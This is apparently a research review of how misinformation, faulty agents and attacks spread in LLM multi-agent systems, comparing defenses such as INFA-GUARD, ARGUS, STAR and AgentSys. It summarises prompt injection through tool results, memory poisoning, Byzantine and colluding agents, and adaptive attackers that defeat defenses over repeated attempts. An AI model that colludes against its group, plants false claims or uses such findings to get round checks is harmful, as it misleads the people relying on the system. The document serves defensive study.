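R = [F(0) + F(1) + 2 × (F(0.2) + F(0.4) + F(0.6) + F(0.8))] ÷ [10 × F(0)]

This approximates the average accuracy over all error rates, relative to accuracy without errors. A group unaffected by errors scores 1, and one whose accuracy falls linearly to zero scores 0.5.

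The finding that links help comes from 30 randomly wired groups that predicted valid chess moves. The numbers of agents and links both varied, so this test can't separate their effects. Later results allow a rough separation, because they cover groups of 10, 15 and 20 agents with one to three links per agent, on chess, mathematics and general knowledge. In randomly wired groups with prompts from OPRO, an existing method for improving prompts, tripling the links raised R by an average of 0.02. Doubling the agents from 10 to 20 while keeping 20 links raised it by 0.08. In *ResMAS*'s own designs, neither change made much difference on average.

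Random errors are also much easier to outvote than a persuasive falsehood. Suppose six of ten agents give random answers to a question with ten options, while the other four agree on the right one. The six random answers will usually be spread over several options, so the right answer wins. If an attacker had talked the six into the same wrong answer, that answer would win by six votes to four. A failed agent in these experiments may also work normally in the next round, when messages from its neighbors can help it. More links should therefore do little harm in this setting, and the result doesn't contradict the finding that a persistent attacker did harm in a well-connected group.

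### A second source or a second route

The same link can help or do harm depending on where the error starts. In the bridge example with the researcher, checker and writer, the true year is 1936 and the false one is 1932. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the checker corrects a wrong year 40% of the time, and that the writer picks the right year half the time when it receives two different ones. Suppose also that we add a link from the researcher directly to the writer.

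Suppose first that the researcher writes 1936, but a fault changes the year to 1932 on the way to the checker. Without the extra link, the writer is right only when the checker corrects the year, which happens 40% of the time. With the link, the writer also receives the researcher's original note, so it is right in those cases and in half of the remaining 60%, or 70% in total.

Now suppose the researcher has read a false passage and believes the year is 1932. The extra link sends 1932 directly to the writer, bypassing the checker. If the checker misses the error, the writer receives 1932 twice. If the checker corrects it, the writer has to choose between two years and is right half the time. Accuracy therefore falls from 40% to 20%.

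| Invented example | No extra link | Link from the researcher | Link from a second researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault in the message | 40% | 70% | 70% |
| Misinformed researcher | 40% | 20% | 70% |

The last column adds a different agent, which has found the right year for itself and reports to the writer. This helps in both cases. In general, if the checker corrects a share c of the errors and the writer resolves a share h of the conflicts correctly, then for the link from the original researcher:

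gain when the message is at fault = (1 − c) × h

loss when the researcher is misinformed = c × (1 − h)

A better checker makes such a link less attractive. If the checker corrected 80% of errors, the possible gain would shrink from 30 points to 10, and the possible loss would grow from 20 points to 40.

The flat structure in *When Messages Go Wrong* has this kind of link, which lets the worker's messages bypass the verifier. The experimenters interfered only with messages and never misinformed the worker, so they tested only the case in which the link can help. In a small follow-up with 18 runs per condition, the flat structure succeeded in every run when the extra link carried intact evidence and failed in every run when the fault hit every path.

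### Different wiring, different answers

Some of the disagreement arises because studies use the same name for different structures. Huang and colleagues use "flat" for a discussion in which all agents reply to each other, while Zhou and colleagues use it for a chain with one bypass. The hierarchical systems that did well in Huang and colleagues' study included two debaters working on the same problem under a judge. The hierarchical system that did badly in Zhou and colleagues' study has one worker under a supervisor, so the evidence has only one path, as in the sequential structure. The two rankings are compatible if a second path or a second worker matters more than having an agent in charge.

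Changing the model made little difference when agents lacked information, but a large one when an attacker tried to persuade them. When messages were at fault, changing the model recovered only 0.2–4.5% of failed runs, compared with 19.3–27.0% for changing to the flat structure, because even a better model can't use evidence it never received. In the persuasion experiments, Yu and colleagues replaced GPT-4o-mini with Claude 3 Haiku, and final accuracy on facts fell from 84.2% to 28.6% in the chain and from 66.8% to 9.4% in the star. The chain was still the best structure and the star the worst. When the attacker defended stereotypes instead of false facts, the normal agents running on GPT-4o-mini rejected them at least 99.8% of the time in every structure, so the choice of structure made almost no difference.

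Experiments also differ in how much agents depend on each other. In the *NetSafe* experiments, every agent has the full question, and without an attacker, ten rounds of communication changed accuracy by between −1.7 and +2.9 points. Because communication helped so little, removing links did little harm. In the workflows of Zhou and colleagues, the deciding agent depends on the worker's evidence. A chain can therefore look safe in one experiment and fragile in the other.

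The studies also produce the final answer differently. *When Messages Go Wrong* uses one deciding agent, and *ResMAS* uses a vote. Yu and colleagues average the normal agents' scores and report no group answer. With five agents, an average of 80% could mean that one agent is always wrong and the others always right, in which case a vote would always be right. It could also mean that all five are wrong on the same fifth of the questions, and then a vote would be right 80% of the time. Averaging favors the chain, because agents far from the attacker rarely hear its claim even at second hand. On facts, the agent at the far end of the chain finished about 10 points higher than the same agent in the cycle, where it sits next to the attacker. If the attacker's neighbor wrote the group's answer, the chain would probably lose some of its lead.

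A more direct test would run the flat and sequential workflows with a misinformed worker, then repeat the runs with the extra link coming from a second, independent worker. If the bridge example is right, the bypass from the misinformed worker would lower accuracy and the link from the independent worker would raise it, even though both structures have the same number of links to the deciding agent.

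## Whether results on short test questions carry over to longer tasks

The agents in the *NetSafe* experiments argued about true-or-false statements, and those in Becker and colleagues' debates filled in blanks in sentences. Companies want agents for work that takes much longer, such as maintaining software. There is little direct evidence on whether results from short tasks predict what happens in such work. Three recent sets of test tasks, MisinfoTask, Colosseum and TAMAS, provide some of this evidence.

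### What short tasks make possible

Short questions have known answers, so a program can score responses instantly and experimenters can easily repeat the test. They also allow some comparisons that are hard to make otherwise, such as the exposure-matched baseline, which needs answers that can match. Three agents can vote on the year a bridge opened, but there is no obvious way to take a majority of three independently written reports, because they will never be identical.

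In a short test, experimenters can also control what each agent knows. Yan and colleagues could decide which character saw which move because everything relevant fitted into one story. In a long project, agents read files, search the web and take notes, and it soon becomes hard to tell which of them have seen evidence against a claim.

Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *COLOSSEUM* that it is much easier to trace a loss to the agents that caused it when a task has only one round of actions. In a long task, a bad result may come from a decision made many steps earlier. The researchers study collusion, in which some agents secretly cooperate against the group's goal, using tasks where agents talk for several rounds before the single round of actions. This design also lets them calculate what the group would have scored if some agents had acted differently, without running the models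 again.

### What short tasks leave out

An agent that learned a bridge's opening year in training can reject a false year from memory, but it would have to check a claim about where a company keeps its customer records. A group may therefore look more resilient on quiz questions than it would be on workplace tasks.

Becker and colleagues' warning relies on agents having something to check a claim against. It helped most on WinoGrande, where agents can fill in the blanks using common sense, but they can't work out where a database is that way.

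A short question ends in a single answer, which an injected false claim either changes or doesn't. A report can reach the right conclusion and still contain a false figure that somebody relies on later, and scoring only the conclusion would miss it.

The most serious objection to generalizing from short tasks is that nothing in them builds on an intermediate error. As an invented example, suppose a false claim enters a project at the start, and one group has a 10% chance of noticing it at each later step. In a second group, the chance starts at 10% but halves with every step because agents see that others have already relied on the claim.

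| Invented example | Claim survives 3 steps | Claim survives 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of noticing stays at 10% | 73% | 12% |
| Chance of noticing halves each step | 83% | 81% |

After three steps the groups differ by about ten percentage points, which an experiment with a hundred tasks could easily miss. After twenty steps, the first group has usually dropped the claim, while the second has usually kept it. We therefore can't tell from a short experiment whether a longer task would let the group recover or only let it build further on the error. Even in the first group, the claim stays in place for an average of eight of the twenty steps, so the group could waste a lot of work and still reach a correct final result.

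### MisinfoTask and ARGUS

Li, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-Aware Identification and Rectification of Misinformation in Multi-Agent Systems*, introduce MisinfoTask, a dataset of more complex tasks, and ARGUS, a defense tested on it. In the 2025 preprint, they argue against relying on simple question answering. The dataset has 108 tasks, which GPT-4o drafted and people then reviewed. Each task comes with four to eight false arguments, and the experimenters inject misinformation at three points in the system.

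Supplying several arguments makes the attack more realistic, since someone spreading a falsehood would normally offer reasons for it. It also makes the results harder to compare with those from short questions, because claims backed by arguments succeeded far more often than bare ones in Xie and colleagues' experiments. If a group did worse on MisinfoTask than on a quiz, the cause could be the stronger attack rather than the longer task.

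ARGUS works in two stages and needs no training. It reasons about the task's goal to find and correct misinformation in the messages between agents. A language model then scores the "misinformation toxicity" of the result, using a prompt that describes what each band of scores means, and judges whether the task succeeded.

According to both the preprint and the conference abstract, ARGUS reduces toxicity by about 28.17% on average and improves task success under attack by about 10.33%. The second figure seems to be a relative improvement, because the success rates in the preprint's main table rise by only about 7.2 percentage points on average, or about eight more tasks out of 108. If so, the undefended systems succeeded on about 70% of the tasks despite the injection.

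The 28% reduction in toxicity also needs careful reading. The judge gave an average score of 1.28 even when the experimenters had injected nothing, so no defense could be expected to bring the score to zero. If the undefended score were 5 (an invented figure), a 28% reduction would remove 1.4 points, which is 38% of the 3.72 points the injection had added. The preprint's introduction gives the reduction as 38.24%. The two percentages might differ because they treat the starting score differently, or because one is left over from an earlier draft.

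### Belief in a false claim and the damage it does

ARGUS reduced toxicity by a larger percentage than it improved task success. The two scales aren't directly comparable, but an experiment by Nakamura and colleagues shows more clearly that false beliefs and damage don't always go together. Their agents, all running on GPT-4.1-mini, arranged meetings so that as many participants as possible could attend. Several adversaries repeatedly told the group that one agent was away on a trip all week. The researchers varied the number of adversaries and tried six types of communication network, including a chain, a star and a fully connected group.

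In most of the networks, belief in the false claim rose roughly in line with the number of adversaries. The joint reward, which measures how good the whole schedule is, changed less. When each adversary instead lied about a different agent, the group lost more reward even though fewer agents believed the claims.

A likely reason is that a false claim about one agent can only spoil the meetings that agent is needed for. Suppose a group has to arrange 20 two-person meetings, and a meeting fails whenever one participant wrongly believes the other is away. Each agent in the following invented example has four meetings, and no two targets meet each other:

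expected meetings lost = number of targets × 4 × share of their partners that believe the claim

A group can lose more meetings even when the average adoption share is lower. If four adversaries all lie about the same agent and convince 80% of its partners, the group loses 3.2 meetings, but it loses 4.8 if they lie about four different agents and convince 30% of their partners.

How often agents adopt a false claim is a poor measure of harm unless the experimenter also knows how much work depends on that claim. Adoption rates can still help trace how a falsehood spreads or which agent first passed it on. But a defense that halves adoption may not halve the damage, so experimenters should also measure the outcome of the task.

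However, Colosseum's agents act only once, and Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out memory and delayed outcomes. A false belief that barely affects this week's schedule might stay in an agent's notes and cause trouble for months. The reward's low sensitivity may therefore be partly due to the short task, in which case adoption would be a better warning of later harm than these results suggest.

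The type of claim probably affected the results too. When the adversaries lied about different agents, belief often stayed low in the star and the fully connected group. The paper's explanation is that no two agents in these networks are more than two steps apart, so agents can cross-check claims with their neighbors. Each agent also knows its own calendar, so the agent being lied about can refute the lie. In the *NetSafe* experiments, where no agent had special knowledge of the disputed facts, the star was the worst structure.

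Nakamura and colleagues also gave every agent an unalterable record of the target's true availability. False belief fell from 8 cases in 40 to none, while the adversaries sent about as many misleading messages as before. This is encouraging for tasks where such a record exists. However, the record was already in the agents' prompts, so the test doesn't show that agents would look it up themselves. Many claims in a long project, such as an estimate of next year's costs, have no such record.

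Their main experiment, which concerns collusion rather than misinformation, gives another reason not to infer agents' actions from their messages. Across 19 models, giving two ordinary agents a private channel raised a judge's rating of collusive talk by 0.51 points on a scale from 0 to 5, but the two agents' advantage over the rest of the group did not detectably increase (the estimate was +0.31, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.52 to +1.19).

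### More domains and more steps

*TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) covers the widest range of subjects: education, law, finance, healthcare and news. Each subject has its own system of four agents. The 100 harmless tasks, such as writing an article and posting it on two social networks, typically take four or five steps and need at least two or three of the agents. Another 300 tasks include an attack, ten for each of six attack types in each subject. The researchers tested ten models, the newest from 2025.

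Most of the attacks try to make an agent use a harmful tool, such as one that extracts passwords or session data, and have little to do with false claims. Two are closer to misinformation. In one, a "Byzantine" agent gives false or arbitrary results, or omits them, which makes it a faulty agent as Huang and colleagues use the term. In the other, two "contradicting" agents with similar jobs deliberately give conflicting information.

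In each of three arrangements of the agents, the Byzantine attack succeeded in 44–47% of tasks on average across the ten models. The contradicting agents succeeded in only 10–23%, possibly because two conflicting answers show that something is wrong, whereas a single false answer can look normal.

Both attacks also count as successful when the task simply fails, so neither figure measures a drop in accuracy. The same systems often fail without an attack. On the harmless tasks, they made only 17–79% of the required tool calls, depending on the model and the arrangement. Some of the tasks counted as successful attacks would therefore probably have failed anyway. Rerunning the attacked tasks with every agent behaving normally would show how many.

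Kavathekar and colleagues also tested an agent that relied only on persuasion, and it failed in every domain, with every model and in every arrangement. They suggest that current models are fairly robust to persuasion alone. This is surprising because one of the models was GPT-4o-mini, and groups of agents running on it were fairly easy to mislead about facts in the *NetSafe* experiments.

The most likely explanation is that the two persuaders had different goals. Persuading an agent to give a wrong answer about physics may be much easier than persuading it to take an action it recognizes as harmful. The *NetSafe* agents also rejected stereotypes almost every time, which fits this explanation. If it is right, neither result would be good evidence about a persuader trying to get a harmless-looking mistake into a long project.

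The range of domains helps show that a weakness isn't limited to one subject, but it is less useful for comparing subjects. Each domain has ten tasks per attack, so one task changes the success rate by 10 percentage points.

### Errors made by the judge

Longer tasks usually need a judge because a program can't compare a report with an answer key. Hiring people to read thousands of reports is expensive, so most researchers use a language model, which makes mistakes. Kavathekar and colleagues compared their automatic scoring with human labels on 140 logs using the F1 score, which is 100% when the scoring identifies every successful attack and produces no false alarms.

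| Attack | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Harmful instruction in the user's request | 100% |
| Harmful instruction in a tool's output | 100% |
| Request posing as an authority's | 90% |
| Colluding agents | 90% |
| Byzantine agent | 80% |
| Contradicting agents | 75% |

The average score is 89%, but scores were lowest on the two attacks closest to misinformation. For the first three attacks, a program could check whether an agent had used a particular tool, but deciding whether a false result misled the group requires interpretation. Long tasks are therefore easiest to score when the false claim would lead to a specific recorded action, such as a payment to the wrong account.

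A judge's errors can change the apparent effect of a defense:

measured rate = true rate × hit rate + (1 − true rate) × false-alarm rate

Suppose a judge catches 80% of successful attacks and mislabels 10% of failed ones as successful. If a defense cuts the true success rate from 50% to 20%, the measured rate will fall from 45% to 24%. That is a drop of 21 points instead of 30, so this kind of error understates the benefit, but the measured rate still falls.

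The measured direction of a defense's effect can be wrong if the judge makes different errors on defended and undefended systems. If a defense leaves explicit corrections in the final report, the judge might mistakenly count them as adoption of the misinformation. It might also score a confident correction favorably when the correction is itself wrong. The preprint on ARGUS reports no comparison of its judge with human ratings, so the size of these errors is unknown. The toxicity score of 1.28 with nothing injected could come from the judge's errors or from the agents' own mistakes.

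Nakamura and colleagues checked their collusion judge against three people, who rated 36 conversations using the judge's three sets of questions. The rank correlation between the judge and the median human rating was 0.67 for the simplest set and 0.37 and 0.42 for the others. The raters also disagreed with each other, and the paper concludes that the judge did about as well as a single rater. With so few conversations, though, the test could have missed a moderate difference between the judge and a rater.

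A rank correlation also can't show whether the scores are too high or too low. A judge that added one point to every rating would still put the conversations in the right order. Replacing the judge with a smaller model lowered the collusion scores, so their level depends on the judge. The human raters checked only the collusion scores, so their ratings don't show how accurately the meeting experiment measured belief in the false claim.

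When comparing defenses, people who don't know which runs had a defense should rate a sample from both groups. Reporting the judge's error rates separately for each group would show whether its errors favor one group.

### What has been tested at both lengths

Some findings have support from both kinds of task, though usually from different researchers using different attacks:

| Finding | Short questions or single functions | Tasks with several dependent steps |
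|---|---|---|
| One faulty agent or damaged message can cause large losses | Yes | Yes, in the 100-task study of message faults |
| Checking messages between agents helps | Yes, on code | Yes, for ARGUS and Xie and colleagues' governance layer |
| With one misinformed agent in three, debate is no better than voting | Yes | Not tested |
| A warning in the instructions reduces the harm | Yes | Not tested |
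| A verified record prevents false belief | Not tested | Only in scheduling, with one round of actions |

Effects on short and longer tasks can go in the same direction but differ in size. Huang and colleagues' best pair of defenses recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy on short programs, while ARGUS made a much smaller difference on MisinfoTask. The defenses, models and attacks all differ, so the gap can't be attributed to task length. Even among short tasks, the losses on code were several times as large as those on translation.

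To isolate the effect of length, an experimenter could give the same agents two versions of one task, each including the same passage with a false opening year for a bridge. In the short version, the group only has to say when the bridge opened. In the long version, it has to write a maintenance plan in which the bridge's age determines the inspections, repairs and budget. Scoring both versions on the year, and the long one also on the budget, would show whether a group that resists the false year in a quiz also resists it when later work depends on it.

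Recovery time is the hardest result to carry over to longer tasks. Xie and colleagues estimated recovery rates from as few as five rounds, and Colosseum's agents cannot correct their schedule after acting. Neither experiment can show whether a group exchanging hundreds of messages would eventually drop a false claim, or how much work it would then have to redo.

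## Defenses tested against fixed and adaptive attackers

A defense that works on both short and long tasks may still fail against a better attacker. *INFA-GUARD* (Zhou et al., January 2026) compares seven defenses under the same attacks. All the attackers were fixed, so the comparison shows how the defenses rank when attackers don't adapt to them.

### Seven defenses, one set of attacks

The seven defenses are INFA-GUARD, which is the paper's own, the existing G-Safeguard and AgentSafe, two versions of AgentXposed, and Huang and colleagues' Challenger and Inspector. In three of the tests, attackers promote wrong answers to questions from CSQA (common sense), MMLU (exams in many subjects) and GSM8K (school mathematics). In the fourth, they try to make agents misuse tools, and in the fifth, they plant false material in agents' memories.

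The agent-level measure is attack success per agent, which here includes ordinary mistakes. The task-level measure is the share of tasks that the group gets right by majority vote or, for tool attacks, the share in which most agents resist. The suffix "@3" refers to a measurement after three rounds of messages, not to three attackers or three attempts.

This table gives attack success per agent after three rounds, in percent. The agents ran on GPT-4o-mini except in the last column.

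| Defense | CSQA | GSM8K | Tool attacks | Memory attacks | CSQA, Qwen3 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3 | 18.0 | 67.5 | 38.3 | 79.3 |
| G-Safeguard | 31.7 | 6.7 | 13.1 | 18.0 | 26.3 |
| AgentSafe | 55.6 | 31.3 | 12.0 | 24.3 | 75.8 |
| Challenger | 45.9 | 14.2 | 27.7 | 28.0 | 72.8 |
| Inspector | 26.9 | 12.4 | 24.3 | 25.5 | 76.3 |
| INFA-GUARD | 23.3 | 6.7 | 2.1 | 6.1 | 13.4 |

AgentSafe's results depend heavily on the type of attack. It hardly helped on CSQA, came second on tool attacks, and did worse than no defense on GSM8K. AgentSafe restricts access to sensitive data and checks that agents are who they claim to be. Neither measure stops a genuine member of the group from giving a wrong answer, which would explain why it hardly helped on CSQA. The harm on GSM8K is harder to explain. After one round, AgentSafe's score was almost the same as the undefended one (7.0% against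 6.7%), and the gap opened later, so the restrictions may have kept agents from sharing corrections. This harm did not occur with Qwen3 agents.

AgentSafe's lead over G-Safeguard on tool attacks is too small to matter. On the task-level measure, G-Safeguard is slightly ahead, at 88.7% to AgentSafe's 88.3%. Most task-level scores are multiples of one sixtieth, which suggests about 60 tasks per test, so a single task would change the score by about 1.7 percentage points.

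Changing the model also changed how the defenses ranked. On CSQA, the Inspector cut attack success by more than half with GPT-4o-mini but by only three points with Qwen3. G-Safeguard did much worse than the Inspector with GPT-4o-mini but beat it by 50 points with Qwen3.

INFA-GUARD had the lowest attack success rate, or tied for it, in nine of the ten combinations of model and test. The exception was tool attacks with Qwen3, which succeeded 0.3% of the time against AgentSafe and 3.7% against INFA-GUARD, although the paper describes INFA-GUARD as the best in every scenario. On average, INFA-GUARD lowered the attack success rate from 43.1% to 10.2%. The abstract reports this as a 33% reduction, but that figure is in percentage points, and the relative reduction is about 76%.

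INFA-GUARD uses a trained classifier to sort agents into attackers, honest agents that an attacker has persuaded, and the rest. It replaces attackers with copies of a trusted agent and has GPT-4o rewrite the persuaded agents' replies. Rewriting those replies seems to help, since attack success after three rounds was 11% higher on memory attacks and 30% higher on tool attacks when INFA-GUARD acted only on the attackers.

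However, the rewriting prompt also instructs GPT-4o to give the correct answer, and GPT-4o is stronger than the GPT-4o-mini agents it corrects. Some of the improvement may therefore come from GPT-4o's better answers, an advantage G-Safeguard lacks because it cuts off suspicious agents without calling a language model. GPT-4o's greater strength can't be the whole explanation, since INFA-GUARD also did well with the much larger Qwen3 model. Having GPT-4o rewrite the replies of randomly chosen agents would show how much its answers contribute.

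On GSM8K, G-Safeguard and INFA-GUARD both scored 6.7% in every round, the same as the undefended system after the first round. The defenses may have stopped the wrong answers from spreading at all, leaving only ordinary mistakes. The published tables have no runs without an attack, so we can't subtract those mistakes or calculate how much of the loss the defenses recovered.

The prompts for the attacking agents came from the earlier work on G-Safeguard, and INFA-GUARD's classifier was trained on labeled examples of attacks. The ranking therefore shows how well each defense, as Zhou and colleagues set it up, handles attacks of a known kind. Within those limits, the large gaps are informative, such as the lead of INFA-GUARD and G-Safeguard over AgentSafe on CSQA with both models. The table doesn't show which defense would do best against an attacker who had studied all seven.

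### What makes an attacker stronger

At least five things can make an attack stronger: more attackers in the group, more persuasive arguments, a better position, knowledge of the defense, and more attempts. Becker and colleagues varied the number of misinformed agents, Huang and colleagues varied the error rate, and Xie and colleagues varied both the justification and the place where the claim entered. Position also includes timing. In *AGENTSYS*, Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) found that in undefended runs with four tool calls, injected instructions succeeded 61% of the time when they arrived with the first tool result and 15% when they arrived with the second.

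An adaptive attacker differs from a fixed one by knowing about the defense and making repeated attempts, and either difference can change which defense looks better. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker wants a group of agents to accept a false opening year for a bridge. Defense A is a language model that reads every message and misses a false year 5% of the time, at random. Defense B is a program that checks every year against an official register of 90% of bridges, so it catches every false year for a listed bridge and none for an unlisted one.

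For A, each new attempt is another chance:

success within n attempts = 1 − (1 − 0.05)ⁿ

For B, repeating the claim about the same bridge makes no difference.

| Invented example | 1 attempt | 2 attempts | 5 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success against A | 5% | 10% | 23% | 54% |
| Attack success against B | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

A would rank first in a test with one attempt per bridge, and B would rank first in a test with five. Suppose the attacker gets only one attempt but knows about the register and can choose the bridge. It picks an unlisted one and always succeeds against B, while its chance against A is still 5%. Attackers can't be placed on a single scale from weak to strong, because more attempts favor B while knowing about the register favors A. An experimenter has to state what the attacker knew and how many attempts it had.

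### Attackers that cooperate

Researchers have tested hostile agents in group discussions since at least 2024, when Amayuelas and colleagues examined attacks on debates between language models in *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack*. *Defending LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Against Cooperative Attacks with Sentence-Level Rectification* (Luo, Zheng and colleagues, May 2026) examines attackers that work together. Two of the five agents are attackers, and the group votes after three rounds. The attackers act independently in one condition, while in the other each sees what its ally has written and takes it into account.

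The tests used 400 questions from each of three datasets, with three models. Without a defense, groups answered 35.7% of questions correctly when the attackers were independent and 30.3% when they cooperated. This is a drop of 5.34 percentage points, or 15% in relative terms, though the abstract reports it as a relative drop of 5.34%. Most of the drop comes from GPT-5-Nano, whose accuracy fell by almost 12 points on average, compared with about 3 for Qwen-Plus and about 1 for GPT-3.5-Turbo. GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy had little room to fall, since it started at only 18%.

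The table shows the share of questions answered correctly, averaged over the nine combinations of model and dataset in the published results. STAR, Luo and colleagues' own defense, uses a language model to check and correct messages sentence by sentence.

| Defense | Independent attackers | Cooperating attackers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.7% | 30.3% |
| Challenger and Inspector | 47.7% | 43.3% |
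| ARGUS | 49.3% | 47.7% |
| BlindGuard | 55.9% | 48.2% |
| G-Safeguard | 56.5% | 59.3% |
| STAR | 70.0% | 69.6% |

BlindGuard and G-Safeguard both look for suspicious agents in the pattern of messages. They were practically tied against independent attackers, but G-Safeguard was 11 points ahead against cooperating ones. The ranking clearly reversed in one combination, GPT-5-Nano on CSQA, where BlindGuard led 46.75% to 34.25% against independent attackers but trailed 28.75% to 45.25% against cooperating ones.

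G-Safeguard did better against cooperating attackers than against independent ones in seven of the nine combinations, even though the cooperative attack was stronger against undefended groups. Perhaps agents that support each other's false claims are easier to detect, though the published experiments don't test this. An attack's strength therefore depends partly on the defense, and experimenters can't measure it on undefended systems alone.

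These attackers adjust to each other and to the discussion but not to the defense, so the experiment doesn't show how well STAR or G-Safeguard would perform against an attacker that studies the defense and adapts to it.

### Fifteen attempts instead of one

*Adaptive Adversaries*, published in July 2026, directly measures how much attackers gain from repeated attempts. It tests single agents, and most of its 21 scenarios are about leaked secrets or improper approvals, so its rates don't carry over to misinformation in multi-agent systems. But its method of varying the attacker would also work for groups of agents.

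In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro attack and defend in every pairing, 945 times in all. An attacker had up to 15 attempts and could see the defender's earlier replies, while the defender started afresh each time. Attacks succeeded against the three defenders 0%, 0% and 1% of the time on the first attempt, and 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8% of the time when all 15 attempts in the same runs were counted. The success rate was still rising at the fifteenth attempt, so it would probably be higher if attackers had more attempts.

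Jain and colleagues call this measure "ASR@15", where the number has a different meaning from the "@3" in *INFA-GUARD*. ASR@15 counts a run as a success for the attacker if any of the 15 attempts worked, so allowing more attempts can't lower it. The "@3" measure records the state of the group after the third round, and it can fall between rounds if agents recover. With INFA-GUARD in place, for example, the success rate of tool attacks fell from 6.2% after one round to 2.1% after three.

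More attempts help even an attacker that learns nothing, as with defense A in the bridge example. To separate the effect of learning from that of extra attempts, the researchers gave some attackers 15 attempts without letting them see their earlier attempts or the replies. Those attackers won none of 36 contests, while attackers that could see the history won 13 of 36. The comparison used only three scenarios, but the difference is too large to attribute to chance. Running a fixed attack 15 times would therefore be a poor substitute for testing with an attacker that learns.

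Reusing successful attacks is also a poor substitute for adapting attacks to each defender. When the researchers replayed successful sequences, the attacks worked 67% of the time against the defender that had originally failed, but only 12% of the time against the other two. Attacks developed against one system can therefore make a different system look secure merely because nobody has yet looked for its weaknesses. This calls for caution when a new defense is tested with attacks from an older paper.

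In a separate test, attacks succeeded in 57% of runs when the defender started afresh and in 31% when it remembered the earlier attempts. Agents in a group usually remember earlier rounds, so they might recognize a repeated attack more easily than these single defenders did. But memory can also keep a false claim in their context, which is one reason early injections do more harm.

### How much surviving an adaptive attack proves

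In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues used adaptive attacks to get past 12 language-model defenses. The attacks had success rates above 90% against most of the defenses, although the original evaluations had found rates near zero for the majority.

AgentSys held up much better in tests by Wen and colleagues, who designed it. With agents running on GPT-4o-mini, the standard attack succeeded 30.66% of the time without a defense and 0.78% of the time with AgentSys. The success rate rose to 1.43% when the researchers tailored the attack to the defense's design, and to 2.06% when an automated attacker refined its attempts after each failure. These figures are averages over four settings. In the banking setting, the automated attacker succeeded 6.94% of the time.

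The low rates are plausible because AgentSys limits what an attacker can reach. The main agent never reads a web page or file directly. It specifies in advance which pieces of information it needs, such as a name and an address, and a temporary agent reads the document and returns only those. Most of an injected instruction therefore never reaches the main agent, even if the attacker knows how the system works.

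The evidence would be stronger if an independent team had run the attacks. One successful attack shows that a defense can fail, but a failed attack may only mean that the attacker didn't try hard or long enough. People who missed a weakness when designing a defense may also miss it when attacking that defense. Still, the results show that a defense that works against a fixed attacker doesn't always fail when the attacker adapts.

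The tests of AgentSys also used injected instructions rather than false claims. Isolation can keep the main agent from following instructions in a document, but someone still has to check the document's facts. If the main agent asks for the year a bridge opened and the document says 1932 instead of 1936, the temporary agent returns 1932 in the requested format, and nothing in the format reveals the mistake.

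### Honest errors don't study the defense

Despite the criticism of fixed attackers, many false claims in a multi-agent system have no attacker behind them and come instead from sources such as a misinformed agent or a damaged message. These errors aren't tailored to get past the defense, so a fixed injection is the right kind of test for them.

A developer testing a defense against honest errors wants to know the average share it catches, so the injected errors must resemble the ones that actually occur. For an attacker, the developer wants to know the worst case, because the attacker will keep using whatever works. In the bridge example, B's 10% failure rate is a fair forecast of how many honest mistakes get through if mistakes about listed and unlisted bridges are equally common, but it would be a very poor forecast for an attacker that knows which bridges the register leaves out.

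The reply has limits, because honest agents can also make several attempts. Xie and colleagues' governance layer returns a contradicted claim to its sender for rewriting. A misinformed agent may rephrase the claim, add a reason and send it again, and one of the versions may get through. Experimenters who study honest errors should therefore let the misinformed agent respond to corrections, and count the claim as stopped only if no later version gets through.

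Claims of success should match the test. A defense that catches 95% of errors chosen in advance can be described as reducing the harm from errors like these. Calling it secure against malicious agents requires testing it against an attacker that knows about the defense and has a stated number of attempts.

### True messages that a defense blocks

As AGrail's results in the experiments of Xie and colleagues showed, a defense can keep false claims out by stopping the group from working. A study therefore also needs to report how often the defense blocks something true:

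false-alarm rate = true messages blocked ÷ all true messages

Wrongly blocking even a small share of true messages can do a lot of damage, because true messages usually far outnumber false ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of 1,000 messages are false, and that a defense catches 90% of the false messages and wrongly blocks 5% of the true ones. It blocks 18 false messages and 49 true ones, so almost three quarters of the messages it blocks are true. If a task needs ten true messages to get through, there is only a 60% chance that all of them will.

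A test in which attacks are common can hide the problem. If 500 of the 1,000 messages were false, the same defense would block 450 false messages and 25 true ones, and only about 5% of the blocked messages would be true. The false-alarm rate is 5% in both cases, so experimenters should report it separately and also run the defense on tasks with no attack.

Wen and colleagues provide unusually clear evidence of the cost, because they give the share of tasks completed without an attack next to the attack success rate:

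| Defense | Attack success | Clean tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7% | 63.5% |
| PIGuard | 0.9% | 43.3% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 30.0% |
| IsolateGPT | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| AgentSys | 0.8% | 64.4% |
| AgentSys, cleaning every tool result | 0.2% | 50.9% |

Attacks succeeded about as often against PIGuard as against AgentSys, but the agents' completion rate on clean tasks was 21 percentage points lower with PIGuard. IsolateGPT and CaMeL stopped every attack but made the agents far less useful. The last row shows the same trade-off within AgentSys, which normally removes suspicious text from a tool result only after a check has failed. Removing it every time stopped a few more attacks but lowered the completion rate on clean tasks by more than 13 points, apparently because the agents also lost information they needed.

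The share of clean tasks completed is only an indirect measure of false alarms. A defense can lower it in other ways, and Wen and colleagues attribute the losses of CaMeL and IsolateGPT to rigid rules about which steps an agent may take. An agent may also complete a task despite a false alarm by asking again. It is still useful to have this share alongside the false-alarm rate, because it shows how much the defense's mistakes reduce task completion.

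The studies of groups report less about false alarms. *INFA-GUARD* gives no false-alarm rate, although its classifier's training includes a penalty meant to reduce false alarms. Luo and colleagues report that STAR identified more than 70% of the malicious agents, but that figure doesn't count the honest agents STAR wrongly flagged. Flagging all five agents in a group with three honest ones would score 100%. STAR leaves flagged agents out of the final vote, so a false alarm can remove a correct vote.

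False alarms are a particular problem with misinformation because a correction often looks unusual. If four agents have accepted a false year and the fifth objects, a defense that looks for unusual behavior might flag the fifth. INFA-GUARD also treats agents close to a suspected attacker as more suspicious, which could count against an honest agent connected to one.

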